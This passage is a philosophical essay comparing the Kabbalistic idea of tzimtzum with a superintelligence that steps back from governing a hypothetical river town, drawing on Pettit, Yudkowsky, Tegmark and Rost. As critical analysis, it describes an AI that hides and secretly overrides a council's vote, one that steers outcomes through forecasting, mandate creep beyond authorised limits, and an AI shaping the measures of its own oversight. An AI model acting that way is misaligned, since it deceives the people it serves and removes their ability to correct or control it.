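Goldschmidt and Lebens suggest something like this when they say that even our free will is subject to God's veto. But a veto is much less than authorship, just as an editor who may strike out any sentence has not written the ones she keeps. If God only refrains from vetoing the theft, Reuben can be its author, but then Goldschmidt and Lebens must give up their proof from omnipotence. If God writes the theft, Reuben chooses only within the story. So an idealist who wants Reuben to have more of a choice than Raskolnikov must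 suppose that God really holds back part of his will, even if his presence never contracted.

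## Room left by a superintelligence

Reuben's choice at the till seemed to depend less on where God is than on whether God leaves the act to him. A similar question arises about a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything. If it could run people's affairs but stepped back from some part of them, people might be free in that part, or they might still be under its control with more room to act.

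### Tzimtzum in writing on AI

Very few writers have connected tzimtzum to AI, and most of them ask other questions. The most sustained attempt comes from Reshimu, a company that builds software for governing AI agents and is named after the residue of light that stays in the void.

In *The Tzimtzum Problem*, an essay by the company Reshimu, human beings take God's place. A person's intention is full of unspoken assumptions, so it has to shrink into a definite instruction before a machine can act on it. In the essay's example, someone asks a group of AI agents to audit inactive customer accounts. One agent decides that "inactive" means no login for 90 days, another writes a database query, and a third chooses what goes into the summary. Each works only from what the previous agent passed on, so the result can be wrong even if no agent rebels. The company's remedy is to write down the original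 intention and check every later step against it. The residue stands for whatever survives of that intention.

In *The Generative Limit*, an essay for the same company, Rosenberg draws on Shalom DovBer's *Samach Vav* to argue that limiting what passes through also creates something able to receive it. He applies this to the layers of an AI system, where designers choose what each layer exposes to the next. He thinks AI safety depends mainly on these choices, not on filtering the final output, and he insists that the parallel is more than a metaphor. But limiting the information a program receives does not create the program, which somebody still has to write. Chabad's parable of the teacher and pupil has the same gap, since limiting the lesson does not create the pupil.

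An opinion piece in The Jerusalem Post, written with an AI as "an editorial collaborator", comes closer to the subject of freedom. It interprets tzimtzum as teaching that hiddenness makes freedom possible, and contrasts this with engineers' attempts to eliminate uncertainty. It warns against handing human judgement to machines but doesn't consider a machine that withdraws. First Things' *AI and Jewish Mysticism*, a report on a panel discussion in New York, never mentions tzimtzum, though its author holds that divine light fills even the silicon in an AI's processors. Drob, in *How to Create a Golem*, uses the sefirot to ask whether a digital person is possible.

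None of these writers asks whether people would be free where an AI had stepped back, and those who ask a similar question don't use the doctrine of tzimtzum.

### A hidden protector, fixed rules and a kindly master

One of the twelve possible futures in the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) contains a "protector god". *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) describes this as an almost all-knowing and all-powerful AI that makes people as happy as it can. It steps in only when they will still feel in control of their lives, and it conceals itself so well that many of them doubt it exists.

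Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, had already explained in 2009 why a feeling of control isn't enough. In *Free to Optimize* he describes two ways that help from a much stronger agent can do harm. The help may be so thorough that people's choices no longer affect what happens to them. Or people may be so sure of it that they stop using their own abilities, as some heirs to large trust funds do. An AI could avoid the second harm by hiding its help, but not the first. Yudkowsky thinks people are entitled to want actual control over their lives, not just the belief that they have it, much as they may want a lover who is a real person rather than a convincing puppet.

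His alternative comes from legal precedent. Yudkowsky had thought it absurd for judges to defer to predecessors who knew less than they did, until he learned that following precedent makes the law predictable, so people can plan. A superintelligence could likewise give people a world with better rules and then leave them alone. People don't pray to gravity to spare an aeroplane, because gravity makes no exceptions. They learn how it works and build accordingly. But they would pray to an AI that might make exceptions. In a later summary, *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky asks for stable rules "that are the same for everyone".

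The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of *domination*. One person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere, at his own discretion, in choices the other is in a position to make, whether or not he ever does. A slave whose kindly master never interferes is therefore still unfree. Pettit thinks it absurd to call this slave free, as we would have to if freedom only meant that nobody interferes. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, recalls Pettit's comparison with a horse given free rein, which goes where it likes only for as long as its rider allows.

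Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, starts from single choices to explain what it is for a person to be dominated. A choice is a set of options, each of which the person must be able to realise or not as he wishes. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this conception of freedom to AI, on the ground that being free takes more than "going about life unimpeded".

The philosophers Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter doubt that Pettit needs a new idea of freedom. They think the ordinary idea, that other people make us unfree by preventing us from doing things, can explain what is wrong with having a master, since even a kind master may well prevent us from doing something. *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) argues that Pettit's reply to them leaves him with a problem about domination that people regard as consistent with their own best interests.

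This dispute matters more for AI than for human masters because a machine might be far less likely than a person to lose its temper or change its mind. A reliably restrained AI could leave people almost entirely free if freedom depends on how likely interference is, but no amount of restraint is enough if freedom depends on whether the AI is able to interfere.

Pettit's freedom also differs from the freedom Reuben needed. The kindly master's slave can decide whether to tell the truth, and deserves credit for telling it, but can make such decisions only because the master allows it. By Pettit's standard, no reading of tzimtzum makes a creature free, because God could intervene under every reading. Luck reaches a similar conclusion without mentioning tzimtzum, arguing that if a friendly superintelligence's power over us is a reason not to want one, God's power is a reason not to want God to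 exist. This holds even for a God who never intervenes, since nobody could remove him from power or look him in the eye as an equal.

### One town, four withdrawals

In a hypothetical river town of twenty thousand people, a superintelligence used to run the waterworks, the clinic and the budget, but has now handed the government back to an elected council. The council can afford a flood wall or a school, but not both, and the AI expects a flood.

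The superintelligence might step back in four ways, which leave different things in place. Here "presence" means its machines or programs are at work in the town, and "sustaining" means it keeps running the services people need to live.

| Version | Presence | Sustaining | Knowledge | Power to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gone but watching | Removed | Removed | Stays | Stays if it can return |
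| Present and hidden | Stays, in secret | Stays, in secret | Stays | Stays, and it uses it |
| Power kept, use limited | Can stay or go | Can stay or go | Stays | Stays, under a promise |
| Only rules and infrastructure | Removed | Only through what it built | Removed | Removed |

In the first version, the AI removes its machines but leaves cameras, like Ricchi's king at the window, and the town runs its own waterworks. If the AI has no way back, people lose some privacy to the cameras, but the council still controls its vote. If the AI could return within the hour, councillors may vote for whatever they think it would like, even if it has never expressed a view. The AI is equally far away in both cases, so the difference comes from its power to return.

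The second version is Tegmark's protector god on a small scale. The AI has told everyone it is leaving, but its programs still run the pumps and it listens to the council's meetings. The council votes for the school. That night, unnoticed machines strengthen the riverbank so that it holds when the flood comes.

Nobody drowns, which counts heavily in the AI's favour. But the vote made no difference to whether the town flooded. The council thought it was choosing both a school and a risk, but it had no control over the risk. The residents have also come to believe something false about their river, and may now build houses on the flood plain.

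An AI that hid in the pumps and only pumped water would not have this effect on the vote. Chabad's God also hides while he sustains everything, and his hiding gives Reuben a temptation to resist or give in to. The protector god hides so that people won't notice it changing the results of their decisions, which means they can't object.

In the third version, the AI publicly promises to act only when many lives are at stake. This is the closest to Meir Simcha's contraction of will, in which God could decide the matter but declines to. The council does settle everything below the threshold, but for Pettit it governs only with the AI's permission.

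The town might keep an off switch. Pettit assumes that a hindrance reduces someone's freedom only if it isn't subject to that person's own will, so a town that could dismiss its guardian need not be the guardian's subject. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, doubts that the switch would help much. Rost considers a superintelligence with a narrow mandate, above local governments that keep all their other powers. People can suspend it and must periodically reauthorise it. Rost argues that it dominates them even if it tries to keep to its mandate, because its power comes from the gap in ability between it and them. Redesigning the institution, the usual remedy for domination, can't close that gap, and a legal right to overrule the AI means little if people can't enforce it.

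Rost also describes three ways a narrow mandate tends to grow, none of which requires bad faith. The council might see how well the AI handles floods and vote to give it the clinic, and later the schools. In an epidemic the AI might go beyond its mandate, and a grateful town might approve afterwards. Or the mandate's boundary might blur, because flood safety depends on where people build, which depends on rents and roads. Rost thinks constitutional limits, emergency plans and an independent referee could slow the growth, and that several AIs checking one another might help with domination too. But Rost thinks existing theory can't explain what it would mean to control so superior an agent.

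Luck thinks some domination is worth accepting. In Luck's example, people grow so corrupted by luxury that they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might rival them, and a friendly AI stops them. That seems a better future than one in which the AI could not act against its makers' wishes. Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" rather than maximum freedom, and compares the AI to parents, who rightly have some power over their children that the children don't control.

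The example is persuasive about mass murder but less so about the flood wall, where the council is mostly risking the lives of people who elected it, though their children had no vote. Luck's argument also justifies domination without removing it, and it depends on having the right kind of dominator, which Luck isn't confident a superintelligence would be. The residents would struggle to find out whether it was, because, as Rost points out, such an AI could anticipate and shape the measures by which people judge its record.

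In the fourth version, the AI builds flood gates that close at a fixed water level, writes a short code of law and dismantles itself. Residents can learn what the gates will and won't do, and use that to decide about the wall. Pettit's objection no longer applies, at least to the AI, because a gate that nobody controls has no will to impose on people, even if it gets in their way as a hill can.

This version leaves the town freest, provided that the residents can understand, repair and change what the AI left. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought they might not be able to, because rules that reliably made life better might have to be so complicated that living under them would be like living under an alien mind. Yudkowsky concedes that modern law already fails his test, because nobody can know all of it. If the residents can't change the code, they also remain bound by the decisions of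 a founder who can no longer hear their complaints.

The fourth version also leaves nobody to deal with a danger that the rules don't cover, such as a neighbouring town building a superintelligence that won't step back. Another of Tegmark's scenarios addresses this with a "gatekeeper" that prevents the creation of any rival but otherwise interferes as little as it can. In Conn's summary, this stops technological progress forever. A gatekeeper also has to keep enough power to stop rivals, so the town would be back in the third version.

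### A forecast made before leaving

Even the fourth version could leave the council less free than it looks. Suppose that before the AI left, it compared thousands of arrangements of gates, taxes and streets, and forecast how the council would vote under each. It wanted the wall, so it chose an arrangement that would lead the council to vote for it. Ten years later the councillors argue for a week and vote for the wall. By then the AI is absent, knows nothing and can't intervene, so the table doesn't show that it steered them.

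Yudkowsky gives a similar example involving money. An AI forecasts that a man will earn $999,750. It wants him to have at least a million, so it gives him $250 and leaves. On one view, he earned 99.975% of the money himself. On another, his earnings made no difference, because if he had been going to slack off, the AI would have foreseen it and given him the whole million.

On the second view, oddly, the AI can give the man more and interfere less. Suppose it gives him a flat million, whatever he is going to do, and he then earns his $999,750. The gift is four thousand times the $250, but every dollar he earned left him a dollar richer than he would otherwise have been. If the AI had been aiming for him to end up with exactly $1,999,750, though, it would have interfered no less than it did with the $250.

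Yudkowsky accepts that a man's control over his life depends on how an AI reasoned and not on what it gave him, though this may seem strange. He wouldn't care who cured cancer or how, but he thinks people may reasonably care how they come to have the lives they have. Another commenter on the essay suggested a clearer test, asking what the AI would have done if the person had worked harder or less hard. Under this test, the AI's private reasoning matters only if it affects how the AI would have acted.

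The same test applies to the town. Suppose the council had preferred the school. If the AI would then have left a different arrangement that also led to the wall, the council's preference made no difference to whether the town got a wall. But if the AI would have left the same gates and taxes anyway, because the gates were sound and the taxes fair, the council made the decision, even if the AI knew what it would choose.

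So the harm comes from choosing the starting conditions to produce a particular vote, not merely from knowing how the vote will go. An AI could avoid the harm by choosing rules on general grounds, without forecasting individual votes. This is close to Yudkowsky's request that "a good initial choice of rules" make life go well, without any pressure on individual lives. Michael Abraham thought God could not make Reuben free merely by covering his own eyes. Not looking works better for an AI, because it can't select for a vote it hasn't forecast.

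A creator who knows everything can't use this remedy. If God chose this world over others because Reuben steals in it, then contracting his will when Reuben reaches the till comes too late. Meir Simcha, who kept God's foreknowledge, would have to add that God did not choose the world because of Reuben's decision. Abraham doesn't need this addition, since on his view God didn't know what Reuben would decide.

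### Where the comparison fails

A machine can literally leave a place. Its computers stand in particular buildings and reach the town through cables and radio signals, which somebody can cut. Ricchi had to accept God's withdrawal as a mystery and Ergas thought it impossible, but an AI's withdrawal is an ordinary event that involves no contradiction. Emden's problem has no counterpart here because the AI never filled the town. The streets had room to exist while it was there, and its departure makes room only for people's decisions.

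People also don't depend on an AI for their existence. Shneur Zalman criticised those who pictured God as a craftsman whose product keeps its shape after he leaves, but that picture fits an AI. If it switched itself off, the residents would still exist. Losing the water pumps could kill people, but residents could also dig wells or move away. In Luria's story nothing can survive without some of God's light, and under every reading God continues to sustain the world. The fourth version of the town therefore has no real equivalent in the Kabbalists' accounts.

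The order of events also differs. People governed towns long before AI existed, so a superintelligence that steps back is returning control to them or declining to take it. God's contraction comes before any creatures exist, so they have no earlier independence to recover.

Shneur Zalman's God hides so that he can be a king with subjects, and Luzzatto's wants people to earn the good he gives them. The Kabbalists did not suppose that God contracted to free people from a master. A believer could admit that every reading of tzimtzum fails Pettit's test and not be troubled, because he trusts God. The townspeople have no such assurance about a superintelligence, because other people built it and might have built it badly.
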